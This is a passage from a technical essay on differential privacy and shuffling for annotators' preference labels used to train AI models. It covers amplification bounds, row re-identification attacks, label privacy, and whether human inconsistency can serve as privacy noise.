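Most of the gap between 0.34 and 0.06 comes from simplifications that Feldman and colleagues made to get a short formula. Computing the clone argument numerically, without them, gives about 0.09. The formula allows for half the expected number of clones, although with 1,325 expected there would almost never be fewer than 1,150. It allows for a split between yes-type and no-type clones that is 5.5 standard deviations from even, although 3.6 would be enough. It also replaces a denominator with one that is half as large. These allowances multiply the result by about 1.4, 1.5 and 2, which raises 0.09 to 0.40, and the logarithm then reduces that to 0.34.

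The rest of the gap arises because the proofs give the adversary extra information. The blanket argument counts all 1,937 coin tosses and gives about 0.075, but it assumes the adversary knows which messages are coin tosses. A real adversary would not know this, and that uncertainty provides slightly more privacy, which accounts for the difference between 0.075 and 0.06.

All of these numbers describe the same procedure, so the annotators are equally safe whichever one the organisers quote. The choice matters when organisers use a formula to decide how much noise to add. If they aim for a particular ε and rely on the closed form, they will add more noise than necessary and get less accurate results.

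### Five people, or fifty

With few people, shuffling adds almost no privacy. Suppose five people answer the question at the same settings, and the target's true answer is yes while the other four's is no. The chance that all five messages are "no" is 0.731⁴ × 0.269, or 7.7%. If the target's true answer were also no, the chance would be 0.731⁵, or 20.9%. The ratio between these chances is e, the same as without a shuffler.

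Differential privacy can disregard such an outcome only if its probability is tiny, such as one in a million, and this one has a probability of 20.9%. To claim even ε = 0.9, the organisers would have to accept a δ of 2%. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 0.999995. More varied opinions among the other four would not help, because five identical messages would still have a ratio of e and be far too common to disregard.

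This is a problem for preference data. If everyone else in the group holds the same view, ε remains above 0.999 in a group of 11 (the average for a prepared prompt in Community Alignment) or 17 (for a CoVal prompt). It falls to about 0.75 in a group of 50.

Shuffling begins to help when the expected number of clones is comparable to log(1/δ), which is 13.8 here. The target has an average of 1.5 clones in a group of 5, 5.9 in a group of 17 and 18 in a group of 50. Feldman and colleagues found in numerical tests that amplification disappears abruptly when there are too few clones for the chosen δ. Their theorem requires at least 632 people, which is more than necessary, since some amplification occurs with 50.

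These small-group figures are exact when everyone else gives the same answer. Su and colleagues suspect that for many randomisers this is the worst case for the target, provided that the shared answer differs from both of the target's possible answers when there are more than two options. An adversary can then predict the other messages most easily. Nobody has proved that this is the worst case, so researchers use such cases to find a lower bound on ε and the blanket to find an upper bound.

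### Noise without a finite ε₀

The parameter ε₀ depends on the most revealing message a device could send, however unlikely that message is, so it is a poor guide to some common kinds of noise. Suppose PRISM's software had rescaled its slider ratings to run from 0 to 1 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A noisy value y would be e^(y − ½) times as likely to come from a rating of 1 as from a rating of 0. Since y can be arbitrarily large, so can this ratio, and no finite ε₀ exists. Yet extremely revealing values almost never occur, and Balle and colleagues' formula gives a large blanket, with γ = 0.62.

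Feldman and colleagues extended their theorem to such noise by treating the extreme values as failures, each with a small probability δ₀. These probabilities add up over all participants, so with 3,603 people, δ₀ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the total near 10⁻⁶. ε₀ is then about 6.5, and the theorem would apply only with more than 150,000 people.

Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, avoid ε₀ altogether. They describe a randomiser by a single number, the shuffle index:

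χ = √γ / σ, where σ² = Σ (R₁(y) − R₀(y))² / B(y).

The sum runs over all messages y (for continuous noise it becomes an integral). R₁ and R₀ are the message distributions for the two inputs that are easiest to tell apart, and B is the blanket. A small σ means that one message is weak evidence about which input produced it, and γ is the share of messages that provide cover. For large n, and δ proportional to 1/n,

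ε ≈ (1/χ) · √(log n / n),

so a randomiser with twice the index has half the ε.

Yes/no randomised response at ε₀ = 1 has γ = 0.538 and σ² = 0.854, so χ is 0.79, which gives an upper limit on ε. For a lower limit, Takagi and Liew replace the blanket with the messages of a crowd who all have the same input, which raises χ to 0.96. For 3,603 people, their more precise formula gives an ε between about 0.060 and 0.073, which agrees with the direct calculation.

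With three or more options, the two limits coincide for large n. If Meta's annotators had used randomised response for a choice among four answers, the index at ε₀ = 1 would have been 0.98 and ε about 0.058. More options improve the amplification because the device more often reports an answer that the annotator did not choose.

For the noisy slider, the same formula gives an ε of roughly 0.08 to 0.1 with 3,603 people, whereas the older theorem could not show any amplification. When the noise is large, the index of Gaussian noise is close to its standard deviation (for inputs between 0 and 1). Laplace noise with the same variance has an index about 0.71 times as large. Gaussian noise has no finite ε₀, so a developer who chose between the two by ε₀ would reject it, even though it benefits more from shuffling.

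The index's formulas are approximations for large groups, so they should not be applied to eleven annotators. If a message consists of many numbers, each with Gaussian noise, the blanket shrinks exponentially with the square root of the count. The upper and lower limits on ε then move far apart, and it is an open question how much privacy shuffling adds.

Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation*, then used the index to design noise for estimating averages. They showed that a method with the best possible accuracy in the local model can be less accurate than the best method once there is a shuffler. Their randomiser sometimes sends noise unrelated to the input, and otherwise sends the input with Gaussian noise added. When the group is large and the privacy requirement is strict, the resulting average is almost as accurate as if a trusted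 server had added the noise to the true average.

### Why raw labels gain nothing

Raw labels have no finite ε₀ either, but unlike ratings with Gaussian noise they also have no blanket. Each person always sends their true answer, so no message is possible under both "yes" and "no", and γ is zero. The probability of a clone, e^(−ε₀), is also zero, so no number of people can satisfy the theorem's condition.

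In the earlier example of fifty annotators, an informed adversary found the target's raw answer by subtraction, and subtraction works just as well with 3,603 annotators. Each answer the target could give makes one total certain and the other impossible, so differential privacy holds only with δ = 1, which guarantees no privacy.

A company that has already collected annotators' true preferences cannot obtain an (ε, δ) guarantee just by shuffling its table before release. It could randomise the stored labels and then shuffle them. This would protect annotators from readers of the released file, but the annotators would still have to trust the company with their real answers.

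## How often the best possible attacker finds a person's record

The amplification theorems bound how much a shuffled collection reveals about an annotator's answer, but they don't give the chance that an attacker picks out the annotator's row. Su and colleagues calculated that chance in November 2025, for messages with and without noise. They knew of no earlier formal analysis of such attacks on randomised, shuffled messages.

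### The guessing game

The attack is modeled as a game. The target draws a message from a probability distribution P, and each of the other n − 1 people draws one from a distribution Q. A shuffler puts all n messages in random order. The attacker then names one position in the list and wins if the target's message is there. A blind guess wins with probability 1/n.

The best possible attacker knows P and Q exactly and has unlimited computing power. Nobody knows a colleague's habits that precisely, so a real attacker facing the same messages can't do better on average than this one, even with a language model.

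To win, the attacker must find the message's position, not just its content. In the earlier example, all fifty annotators chose B, so the attacker knows the message's content but has only a one in fifty chance of guessing its position.

### The best guess

Call the shuffled messages z₁ to zₙ. If the target's message is at position g, the probability of seeing this list is P(z_g) multiplied by Q for each of the other messages. That is the same as

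P(z_g)/Q(z_g) × Q(z₁) · Q(z₂) · … · Q(zₙ).

The long product does not depend on g, and before seeing the list the attacker has no reason to favour any position. By Bayes' rule,

Pr[target is at g, given the list] = w(z_g) / (w(z₁) + … + w(zₙ)), where w(z) = P(z)/Q(z).

The best guess is therefore the message with the largest ratio w, with a random choice between ties. No other strategy wins more often.

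In an example with fifty annotators, each submits one raw label, A or B. The attacker believes that the target chooses B with probability 0.9 and that everyone else chooses it with probability 0.6. By that estimate, the target is 1.5 times as likely as any other annotator to submit a B and 0.25 times as likely to submit an A. If the file contains 31 Bs and 19 As, each B has a 2.9% chance of being the target's and each A has a 0.5% chance. The attacker therefore picks any B, which is slightly better than a blind guess with a 2% chance of being right.

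### How often it is right

Over all possible lists, the attacker's success rate is the sum of the probabilities that each list occurs with the target at the guessed position. For one list, that probability is 1/n times the largest ratio times the long product. The product is the probability that the list would have if all n messages, including the target's, came from Q. The sum is therefore an average over such lists:

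success = α + (average of the largest ratio among n messages from Q) / n.

The term α is the probability that the target sends a message nobody else could have sent. For such a message, Q(z) = 0 and the ratio is infinite, so the attacker always finds the target's record.

Let M be the largest ratio among the messages that others could send. The average cannot exceed M, and it approaches M as the list grows, because a long list almost certainly contains a message with a ratio at or near the maximum. The success rate is thus never above

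α + M/n

and comes close to it when n is large. In the example of the fifty annotators, α is zero and M is 1.5, so the attacker wins 3% of the time. The target is as well hidden as in a group of 33 people who all behave alike.

Adding participants reduces M/n but not α. Suppose one annotator is the only person on the project who writes Finnish, and she does so in a fifth of her comments. Her other messages look like everyone else's. The attacker finds her message with probability 0.2 + 0.8/n, which is 21.6% among fifty people and 20.02% among 3,603. Recruiting more annotators cannot lower this probability below 20% unless some of them also write Finnish.

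M can also be large when α is zero. If the target chooses A and only 2% of the others do, M is 50. The attacker then finds the target's raw label 64% of the time among fifty people, because it is often the only A in the file, and 1.4% of the time among 3,603. Shuffling alone therefore gives less anonymity to people with unusual opinions, who may want it most.

One of Su and colleagues' examples could describe a rating slider that runs from 0 to 1. Other people's scores are spread evenly, while the target tends to give higher scores, with probability density x + ½ at score x. In a group of twenty, the best single guess is the highest score, which is the target's 7.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. If the attacker can follow up five candidates, the five highest scores include the target's 34% of the time, compared with 25% for five chosen at random.

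The gap is much wider for passwords. Some servers store a user's real password among fake ones, called honeywords, so that a thief who tries a fake sets off an alarm. People tend to choose popular passwords, so a real one stands out among uniformly random fakes. With twenty entries, a thief can find the real one within three guesses more than half the time, and the list needs about 150 entries to keep the success rate of a single guess below 20%. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of anonymity when the target's message doesn't resemble the rest.

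### A limit for randomised messages

A local randomiser makes α zero, because every device can send any message the target's device can. But the other annotators' answers differ, so no single distribution Q describes their messages. Su and colleagues use clones to deal with this.

Here, a clone is a message drawn from the same distribution as the target's. As in the amplification proof, each of the other messages is a clone with probability e^(−ε₀). Suppose someone tells the attacker which messages are not clones. This can't hurt the attacker, who is free to ignore it. Ruling those messages out leaves the target's message and C clones. Because these all come from the same distribution, any guess among them is right with probability 1/(C + 1).

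The number of clones follows a binomial distribution with n − 1 trials and probability e^(−ε₀). To average 1/(C + 1) over it, we can use the fact that dividing the number of ways to choose m people from n − 1 by m + 1 gives the same result as dividing the number of ways to choose m + 1 people from n by n. The sum then simplifies to

success ≤ (e^ε₀/n) · [1 − (1 − e^(−ε₀))ⁿ] ≤ e^ε₀/n.

With 3,603 people and ε₀ = 1, the attacker finds the target's message at most 1 time in 1,325, compared with 1 in 3,603 by blind guessing. With five people and the same ε₀, the middle expression limits the attacker's chance of success to 0.49, compared with 0.2 by guessing. The simpler bound, e^ε₀/n, gives 0.54, and it exceeds 1 when the group is small and the noise is weak.

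| People | Blind guess | Limit at ε₀ = 1 | Limit at ε₀ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 96% |
| 11 (average for a prepared prompt in Community Alignment) | 9.1% | 25% | 91% |
| 17 (average for a CoVal prompt) | 5.9% | 16% | 87% |
| 50 | 2% | 5.4% | 66% |
| 3,603 | 0.028% | 0.075% | 1.5% |

An attack can come close to these limits. Suppose the target chose B, everyone else chose A, and the attacker knows this. At ε₀ = 1, the target's device is e times as likely as any other to send "B", so the attacker guesses that one of the "B" messages is the target's. With five people, the guess is right 45% of the time. With 3,603, the target's device sends "B" 73% of the time, but about 969 of the others also send it by chance, so the guess is again right about 1 time in 1,325.

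### When the limit can be lower

The factor e^ε₀ allows for the worst possible combination of target and crowd. Su and colleagues also prove a limit of M/n that depends on the target, where M is now the largest value, over all messages y, of

Pr[target sends y] / (lowest probability of y under any answer).

M is at most e^ε₀. For large groups, M/n is the tightest possible bound for a given target, because an attacker who knew that everyone else held the answer least similar to the target's could almost reach it.

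An attacker who can better predict the target's answer can find their row more easily. In the previous example, M equals e because the attacker knows that the target chose B. An attacker who thinks A and B are equally likely expects each message from the target with probability 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 0.269, the lowest probability of either message, gives an M of 1.86, which lowers the limit for 3,603 people to 1 in 1,938.

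A person's record can also be harder to find if their opinion is moderate rather than extreme. If Laplace noise with ε₀ = 1 is added to ratings on a slider from 0 to 1, M is e for a rating at either end and 1.65 for one in the middle. Among 3,603 people, the attacker's chance of finding the right record is therefore at most 1 in 1,325 for a rating at either end and 1 in 2,185 for one in the middle.

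### Finding the row and learning the answer

A row that contains only a binary label is of little use to an attacker. They see one noisy "A" or "B", and the attack works best when they already know the answer. A row is more useful if it also contains information such as a comment or a pseudonym that leads to other rows. These are part of the message too, so the limit of e^ε₀/n applies only if the randomiser covers them.

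As with the unanimous vote, an attacker can learn a person's answer without finding their row, even when the labels are noisy. Su and colleagues make the same point in *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* about any group whose members share an answer. Suppose five annotators follow the same written guideline, so an outsider knows they will agree but not what their answer will be. Each runs randomised response at ε₀ = 1. Their messages have identical distributions, so the outsider can locate a given person's message only 20% of the time. However, the majority of the five messages matches the shared answer 88% of the time, and with fifty people it almost always would.

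An attacker can also find a person's record without learning anything about their answer. For example, an annotator's device might replace the answer with a fair coin toss but add a remark in Finnish about the weather. If the remark is unrelated to the answer, the message reveals nothing about the answer, but anyone who knows which annotator writes in Finnish can find the record.

The limit also assumes that each person sends one message. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and the limit doesn't cover an attacker who combines one person's comparisons.

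### Comparison with central ε and mutual information

For 3,603 people at ε₀ = 1, the direct calculation of central ε gave about 0.06. As the group grows, central ε and the amount that the target's own message adds to anyone's knowledge of their answer both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The chance of finding the row falls faster, in proportion to 1/n, but the attacker's advantage over blind guessing need not shrink. In a group of a million, someone who knew that the target was the only person to choose B could still be 2.7 times as likely to find the row as someone guessing blindly, although the chance would be only 2.7 in a million.

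In a small group, shuffling may hide which row belongs to a person better than it protects their answer. If eleven people answer at ε₀ = 1 and everyone but the target is known to agree, central ε stays above 0.999 at δ = 10⁻⁶, almost the same as without shuffling. An attacker who saw the senders' names would find the target's message every time, but after shuffling the success rate is at most 25%. Organisers would miss this benefit if they quoted only ε, though the 25% alone would overstate how well the answer is protected.

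Su and colleagues' bounds on mutual information show the same contrast. Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty on average, here in units called nats. An evenly balanced yes/no answer contains 0.69 nats of uncertainty, and a position among 3,603 contains 8.2. The shuffled messages can reveal at most 2ε₀ nats about the target's position, which is 2 nats at ε₀ = 1 however many people take part. About the answer they reveal at most roughly

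(e^ε₀ − 1) / (2n)

nats in large groups, or 0.00024 for 3,603 people, even to an adversary who knows everyone else's answer.

The bound on position follows from swapping two people. A list's probability if the target's message is at position 3 differs from its probability if the message is at position 8 by a factor of at most e^(2ε₀), because swapping the target with the person at position 8 changes only two factors in the calculation, each by at most e^ε₀. A larger group does not reduce this ratio, but it does shrink the bound on the answer, because the target's message then has less effect on the totals.

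Both bounds are averages, so a rare list could still reveal much more. Differential privacy is stricter, ruling out such lists except with probability δ.

### What shuffling does for true labels

Shuffling without noise cannot give an (ε, δ) guarantee, but it can still protect annotators from some attackers. Suppose each person's raw yes/no answer is drawn independently from the same distribution, which the attacker knows. The shuffled file then reveals nothing about which record belongs to whom. It reveals roughly 1/(2n) nats about the target's answer, or 0.01 nats for fifty people. Randomised response at ε₀ = 1 would reduce this to about a fifth of that amount if opinions were evenly divided.

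A target's row is best hidden among people who answer the way the target does, but those people may not be the best at hiding the target's answer. For a yes/no answer, Su and colleagues find that in large groups the least information leaks when the other people are equally likely to say yes or no, whatever the attacker believed about the target beforehand. A group expected to split 90 to 10 leaks about 2.8 times as much. Contested questions may therefore leak less about a person's answer than questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

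Su, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *The Information-Theoretic Limits of Hiding Among Decoys in the Shuffle Model*, ask how much better the other messages could hide a person's message if someone designed them as decoys. When people send messages independently, as annotators ideally do, leakage in the worst case falls no faster than 1/n. Decoys coordinated in advance can achieve 1/n². If the decoys can depend on the real message, secrecy can be perfect. For example, adding the opposite answer hides a single yes/no answer completely. But a developer would learn nothing from a file that always contains one "yes" and one "no", so this is not a practical way to protect training labels.

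### How much the attacker knows

*Analyzing the Shuffle Model through the Lens of Quantitative Information Flow* (Jurado, Gonze and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often an attacker correctly guesses a person's answer, which is a different task from finding their row. It concentrates on an uninformed adversary, an attacker who knows nobody's answer and considers every combination of answers equally likely. Before seeing any data, this attacker guesses correctly half the time.

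If each device reports the truth with probability p and nobody shuffles, the attacker believes the target's message and is right with probability p. If people send true answers and someone shuffles them, the attacker guesses the majority answer and is right with probability

½ + K/2ⁿ,

where K is the number of ways to choose ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ people from n − 1 (the brackets mean rounding down). With both noise and shuffling, the second term is multiplied by 2p − 1, which is 0.46 at ε₀ = 1.

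An informed adversary is always right if shuffling is the only protection. With noise as well, their success rate is

½ + ½(2p − 1) · h,

where h is the probability of the most likely total among the other people's messages. As more people join, their total becomes harder to predict and h falls.

| Attacker and protection (ε₀ = 1) | 5 people | 50 people | 3,603 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either attacker, noise alone | 73% | 73% | 73% |
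| Uninformed, shuffling alone | 69% | 56% | 50.7% |
| Uninformed, noise and shuffling | 59% | 53% | 50.3% |
| Informed, shuffling alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Informed, noise and shuffling | 60% | 53% | 50.3% |

Shuffling provides most of the protection against the uninformed adversary. Among fifty people, it cuts the adversary's success rate from 100% to 56%, and noise then lowers it by only another three percentage points. Jurado and colleagues reach the same conclusion for questions with more than two options. They suggest that shuffling alone may offer the best balance of privacy and accuracy against this adversary, since it leaves the totals exact.

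However, the assumption about the attacker's beliefs makes shuffling look more protective. If every combination of answers is equally likely, nearly all large groups split close to 50 to 50, and an attacker learns little about any one person from the majority answer. Real annotators often agree, as in the earlier example, where a 48-to-2 vote left a reader 96% sure of the target's answer. Such votes almost never occur in the hypothetical groups averaged to get the 56%, so that figure isn't a safe estimate for an item where one answer is obviously better.

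Two procedures can give the same guarantee against informed adversaries but reveal different amounts to an uninformed one. Jurado and colleagues compare two procedures that each output a single bit. The first reports the target's bit through randomised response. The second does the same but flips the result whenever the other people's bits add up to an odd number. Someone who knows those bits can undo the flip, so the two procedures have the same ε. To someone who considers all combinations of bits equally likely, only the first reveals anything about the target.

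Some proofs assume an attacker who knows everyone else's answers and more. *Tight Accounting in the Shuffle Model of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses the attacker from Balle and colleagues' blanket proof, who can also remove the other people's truthful messages, which nobody who downloads a dataset could do.

A reader of a released feedback file usually knows more than the uninformed adversary and less than the informed one. They probably don't know how the other ten annotators judged a prepared prompt in Community Alignment, but they may know how opinion on the subject usually divides, and perhaps the target's politics. The attacker in the guessing game is a better model of this reader because that attacker knows distributions but not individual answers, though real readers know the distributions only roughly.

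Informed adversaries are still realistic when groups are small. Some training items in *PrivacyAlign* have two annotators, so each can remove their own answer from the shuffled pair and see the other's. In PRISM, each item has only one annotator, so an attacker who knows who wrote the prompt doesn't need to know anyone else's answer.

Larger groups can be vulnerable if organisers publish more than one version of a file. If an annotator withdraws and the organisers release a new version without that annotator's labels, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and recover the removed labels, however thoroughly both were shuffled. Readers who fit the uninformed model after the first release may no longer fit it after the second.

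## Whether a preference label passes through a local randomiser

The limit of e^ε₀/n on finding a person's record, like the amplification theorems, holds only if a local randomiser produced every message. Su and colleagues state the condition precisely. For any two inputs x and x′, and any message y,

Pr[R(x) = y] / Pr[R(x′) = y] ≤ e^ε₀.

Every message must therefore be possible from every input. If someone with input x could send a message that someone with input x′ could not, the ratio is infinite and no finite ε₀ can bound it. The message y includes everything the shuffler passes on. The input x is whatever the annotator wants to keep private, which may be an opinion, the list of items they rated or something they wrote.

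| What the shuffler passes on | Does it pass the test? | Whose messages hide the target's |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy label on a question that everyone answers | yes | everyone's |
| A raw label | no | nobody's, against an informed adversary |
| A noisy label and its item, assigned at random and in secret | yes | everyone's |
| A noisy label and its item, when the attacker knows who rated what | only the label does | those of people who rated the same item |
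| A noisy label and text that the annotator wrote | no | often nobody's |

### A label on its own

Suppose again that 3,603 people answer one question through randomised response at ε₀ = 1. Anyone could send either message, and a person's true preference changes the probability of each message by a factor of e, so the label meets the condition for a local randomiser. The message doesn't need to include the question because everyone answers the same one. A company could collect such labels by showing all its users the same two answers on the same day, if it discarded the arrival times. Times recorded to the microsecond, as in OpenAssistant's table, would make nearly every message unique.

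More detailed answers can also pass through a local randomiser if the noise covers every part of them. Suppose annotators choose one of two answers and one of five ready-made reasons, which makes ten combinations. Randomised response at ε₀ = 1 reports the true combination with probability e/(e + 9), or 0.23, and each of the other nine with probability 0.085. The ratio between these probabilities is again e. If the device randomised only the choice and sent the true reason, the message would not satisfy the ε₀ limit, because two people with different reasons could never send the same message.

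A raw preference label does not pass through a local randomiser, because an annotator who prefers A never sends "B". The amplification theorems therefore don't apply to Community Alignment, PRISM or CoVal unless the annotators' own inconsistency counts as noise, an argument examined below.

### A noisy label with its item

A developer can't train a reward model on the letter "B" without the prompt and the two answers, so the message has to include them, or at least a number that identifies them.

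Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, dealt with this by protecting only the label. Their definition, label differential privacy, compares two datasets that differ only in one label. In its local version, each annotator's device randomises the label, and the ratio test applies to any two labels. They don't treat the prompts as sensitive, because developers typically take them from public datasets. Randomised response satisfies this definition even though the device sends the item unaltered with the label.

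Adding noise to the label does not make the whole message locally private, because the message also includes the item number. Suppose Ana rated item 17 and Ben rated item 18. Ana might send "17, A" or "17, B", but Ben can send neither, so the ratio of Ana's probability of sending either one to Ben's is infinite, however noisy the labels are. Ben's message also doesn't help hide Ana's label, since a reader looking for it can ignore every row that isn't about item 17.

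That reader has to know that Ana rated item 17. Suppose instead that the organisers draw one of k items at random for each annotator and keep the assignment log secret. Ana's input is now her opinions on all k items. She sends any particular item and label with probability 0.73/k if the label matches her opinion and 0.27/k if it doesn't, and so does Ben. The k cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so the ratio is at most e, and the whole message meets the condition for a local randomiser with the same ε₀ as the label alone.

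Everyone's messages then hide Ana's, including those about other items. With 3,603 people, the privacy blanket gives a central ε of about 0.075, exactly as if they had all answered one question, even if only three of them rated each item. To tell whether Ana holds one set of opinions or the opposite set, a reader can only count how many of the 3,603 rows agree with each, and her row changes that count by at most one. Her opinion on a single item is safer still. With as many items as the 1,146 prompts that Meta prepared in English, there is only a 1 in 1,146 chance that her row is about it. (The calculation assumes independent draws. Organisers who give every item the same number of raters depart from this slightly.)

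Keeping the log secret is difficult. The platform needs it at least until it has paid everyone. Ana also knows which item she rated, as does anyone she complained to about it. If a reader knows her item, her answer is hidden only among those of the people who rated it too, about eleven for a prepared prompt in Community Alignment and between two and six for a training item in *PrivacyAlign*. The earlier calculations showed that shuffling adds little privacy to answers in groups that small.

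Label differential privacy keeps every item fixed and changes one label, so it describes the same situation as a known assignment log. Adding a shuffler to a method with this guarantee would therefore improve the guarantee only within each group of people who rated the same item, unless the organisers could also promise that the assignments were random and secret.

Real assignments are rarely random across a whole project. In Community Alignment's queues, for example, someone who works in Italian will not have rated a prompt in Hindi. If the 500 people in Ana's queue received items at random and a reader knew which queue was hers, the blanket would give an ε of about 0.2 instead of 0.075.

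Letting annotators choose or skip items can weaken privacy more, because the choice depends on the person. Suppose a nurse takes medical items ten times as often as a colleague does. The message "medical item, B" can then be 10 × e, or about 27, times as likely to come from the nurse as from the colleague, which raises ε₀ from 1 to 3.3. The theorem of Feldman and colleagues would then require more than 6,300 people instead of 632. If the colleague never takes medical items, only the nurse of the two could have sent the message, so no finite ε₀ holds.

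### What label privacy leaves open

Even for the label, the guarantee limits only how much an attacker can learn from the randomiser's output. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, express this limit as a bound on the attacker's odds that the annotator preferred B. Seeing the output can multiply or divide those odds by at most e^ε. The attacker is assumed to know the prompt and both answers already, and may be able to guess the label from them.

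Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) examined this problem for machine learning in general in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*. Researchers had noticed that a model trained with label privacy could still recover many of the private labels when run on the public part of its training data. Wu and colleagues argue that this is consistent with label privacy, which limits how much better an attacker can do than the best possible prediction from the public data alone. At ε = 0 the attacker gains nothing over that prediction, but the prediction may already be very good.

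If 95% of people would choose answer B because answer A contains an obvious mistake, a reader can be fairly sure that Ana preferred B even if her device sends "A". This inference does little harm when B is simply the better answer, but it matters more when the item is political and the reader already knows Ana's politics.

Label privacy also does not hide that Ana rated the item. Jiang and colleagues accept that protecting the preference is not enough if the prompts or answers are themselves sensitive. Their approach is meant for cases like OpenAI's summarisation data, where the prompts were public Reddit posts and a model wrote the summaries. It is not meant for sensitive prompts, such as a chatbot user's question about their own medication.

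### Text that the annotator wrote

A message that includes a comment or a self-written prompt usually fails the requirement for local randomisation, whatever the device does to the label. In the invented record at the start, the annotator wrote about teaching newly arrived children for six years. Most of the other annotators have never done this and would not write that sentence.

Anyone could type any sentence, so perhaps no message is impossible, but the ratio of probabilities would still be enormous. If the former teacher would write exactly that sentence one time in a million, and a given colleague one time in 10²⁰, the ratio is 10¹⁴. That means an ε₀ of 32, for which the amplification theorem would require more than 10¹⁶ participants.

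In the guessing game, text that annotators wrote contributes to α, the part of the attacker's success rate that more participants cannot reduce. In Community Alignment, the annotator wrote the latest prompt in 73% of comparisons. If each annotator contributed one randomly chosen comparison, and the attacker could recognise everything the target had written, α would be about 0.73. In PRISM, where participants wrote every prompt, it would be 1. These are upper limits, because few attackers know a person's writing that well. An attacker who relies on style or a few biographical details will find fewer records, but adding noise to the label does not make the search harder.

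Removing names from the text doesn't solve the problem. Rewriting the text with a language model may not solve it either, since this could disguise the style but would probably keep the mention of six years of teaching. The test also requires a known limit on the ratio, which a rewrite doesn't provide.

Randomising a whole record on the annotator's device is hard even when the record contains no text. Chowdhury and colleagues represent each item by a list of numbers of limited size. They can extend their method from the label to the whole record when a trusted party adds the noise. They call the same extension "challenging" when the noise is added on each device, because each person reports only once and the developer can't adapt later questions to earlier reports. They leave it to future work.

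### Whether human inconsistency counts as noise

There is a serious argument that raw labels do pass the test, because people are inconsistent. The usual model of preference labels, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes this inconsistency. Under its formula from the first section, σ(r(a) − r(b)), an annotator who gives answer a the higher score r still chooses answer b some of the time.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* assumes that all scores lie between 0 and some number B. The difference between two scores then lies between −B and B, and the probability of choosing either answer lies between

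1/(1 + e^B) and e^B/(1 + e^B).

The upper limit is e^B times the lower one. If we take the annotator's underlying scores as the input and the recorded choice as the message, the choice passes the test with ε₀ = B. At the two extremes, the annotator behaves exactly like randomised response. If B were 1, shuffling the 3,603 raw answers to one question would give a central ε of about 0.06, without added noise or loss of accuracy.

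*Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) shows how to protect privacy using natural randomness in the data, as seen by the attacker, instead of noise added by a mechanism. This approach suits cases where the attacker has limited knowledge, as most readers of a released preference file have.

People sometimes change their minds about which chatbot answer they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

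If a person chooses their favoured answer with probability q each time, two independent choices agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 68% gives q = 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4 in the model. The "much better" cases give a difference of 1.7 and the "slightly better" ones 0.9. These calculations ignore second judgments that ended in a tie. If we take these figures at face value, the participants were about as noisy as randomised response at ε₀ = 1.4.

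But ε₀ depends on the largest score difference, which an average rate of agreement does not determine. Agreement would also be 68% if people were certain about 36% of the comparisons and chose at random on the rest. B would then be infinite, and more than a third of the labels would contain no noise. Seventy-five repeated judgments from ten people are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

Some preferences are strong, and Community Alignment's attention tests make sense only if careful annotators almost never choose wrongly. If an annotator picks the better of two answers 99% of the time, the answers' scores differ by 4.6, and with ε₀ at that value the theorem requires about 23,000 people. Firm convictions about religion or politics probably produce similarly consistent choices. If so, the noise in human choices is weakest for the opinions that annotators have most reason to hide.

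Assuming a smaller B does not make the labels more private. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* notes that a developer can enforce the limit by clipping or rescaling the scores, but this constrains the reward model and leaves the annotators as consistent as they were. The paper uses the limit to prove that its method learns accurately, so with a wrong value of B the method would lose some accuracy. If organisers relied on the limit for privacy, a wrong value would expose people. *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) raises a similar objection to noiseless methods in general, because they need explicit and restrictive assumptions, in particular that the records are independent draws from a known distribution. It adds that if the natural randomness is too weak, these methods do not reduce the noise that organisers must then add.

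Human inconsistency may also be predictable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful content, and found that the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled out. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. But models such as Bradley–Terry do not distinguish a weak preference from answers given without a preference, or from choices that follow the wording or the order of presentation.

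Noise protects an annotator's privacy only if the attacker can't predict it. Suppose an annotator always picks the first answer shown when undecided. Those choices look random to someone who doesn't know the display order. But an attacker who knows the order, perhaps because the file lists the answers as the annotator saw them, can tell that a choice of the second answer reflects a definite preference.

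An annotator's errors also persist from one label to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will apply the same reading to every item. A local randomiser randomises each label independently, so the errors it introduces into one person's labels are unrelated, but a misunderstanding produces a pattern that can help a reader recognise the annotator's rows.

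The most basic objection is that the argument establishes protection only for the underlying scores, when the recorded choice is what needs protecting. An informed adversary could still recover that choice by subtraction. A tutor at xAI who labelled against the guidelines would take little comfort in knowing they might have chosen differently on another day, because the employer would object to the label in the file. With randomised response, the tutor could truthfully say that the device may have reversed their choice.

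If human choices are noisy, device noise adds to the protection of the underlying scores. With B = 1 and ε₀ = 1, each message has a probability between 0.39 and 0.61, a ratio of 1.54, so the effective privacy parameter is 0.43. But the organisers can promise only ε₀ = 1, because they control only the device's noise. They must also account for the combined noise in training, since choices that have gone through randomised response no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model, as *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* (2024) shows.

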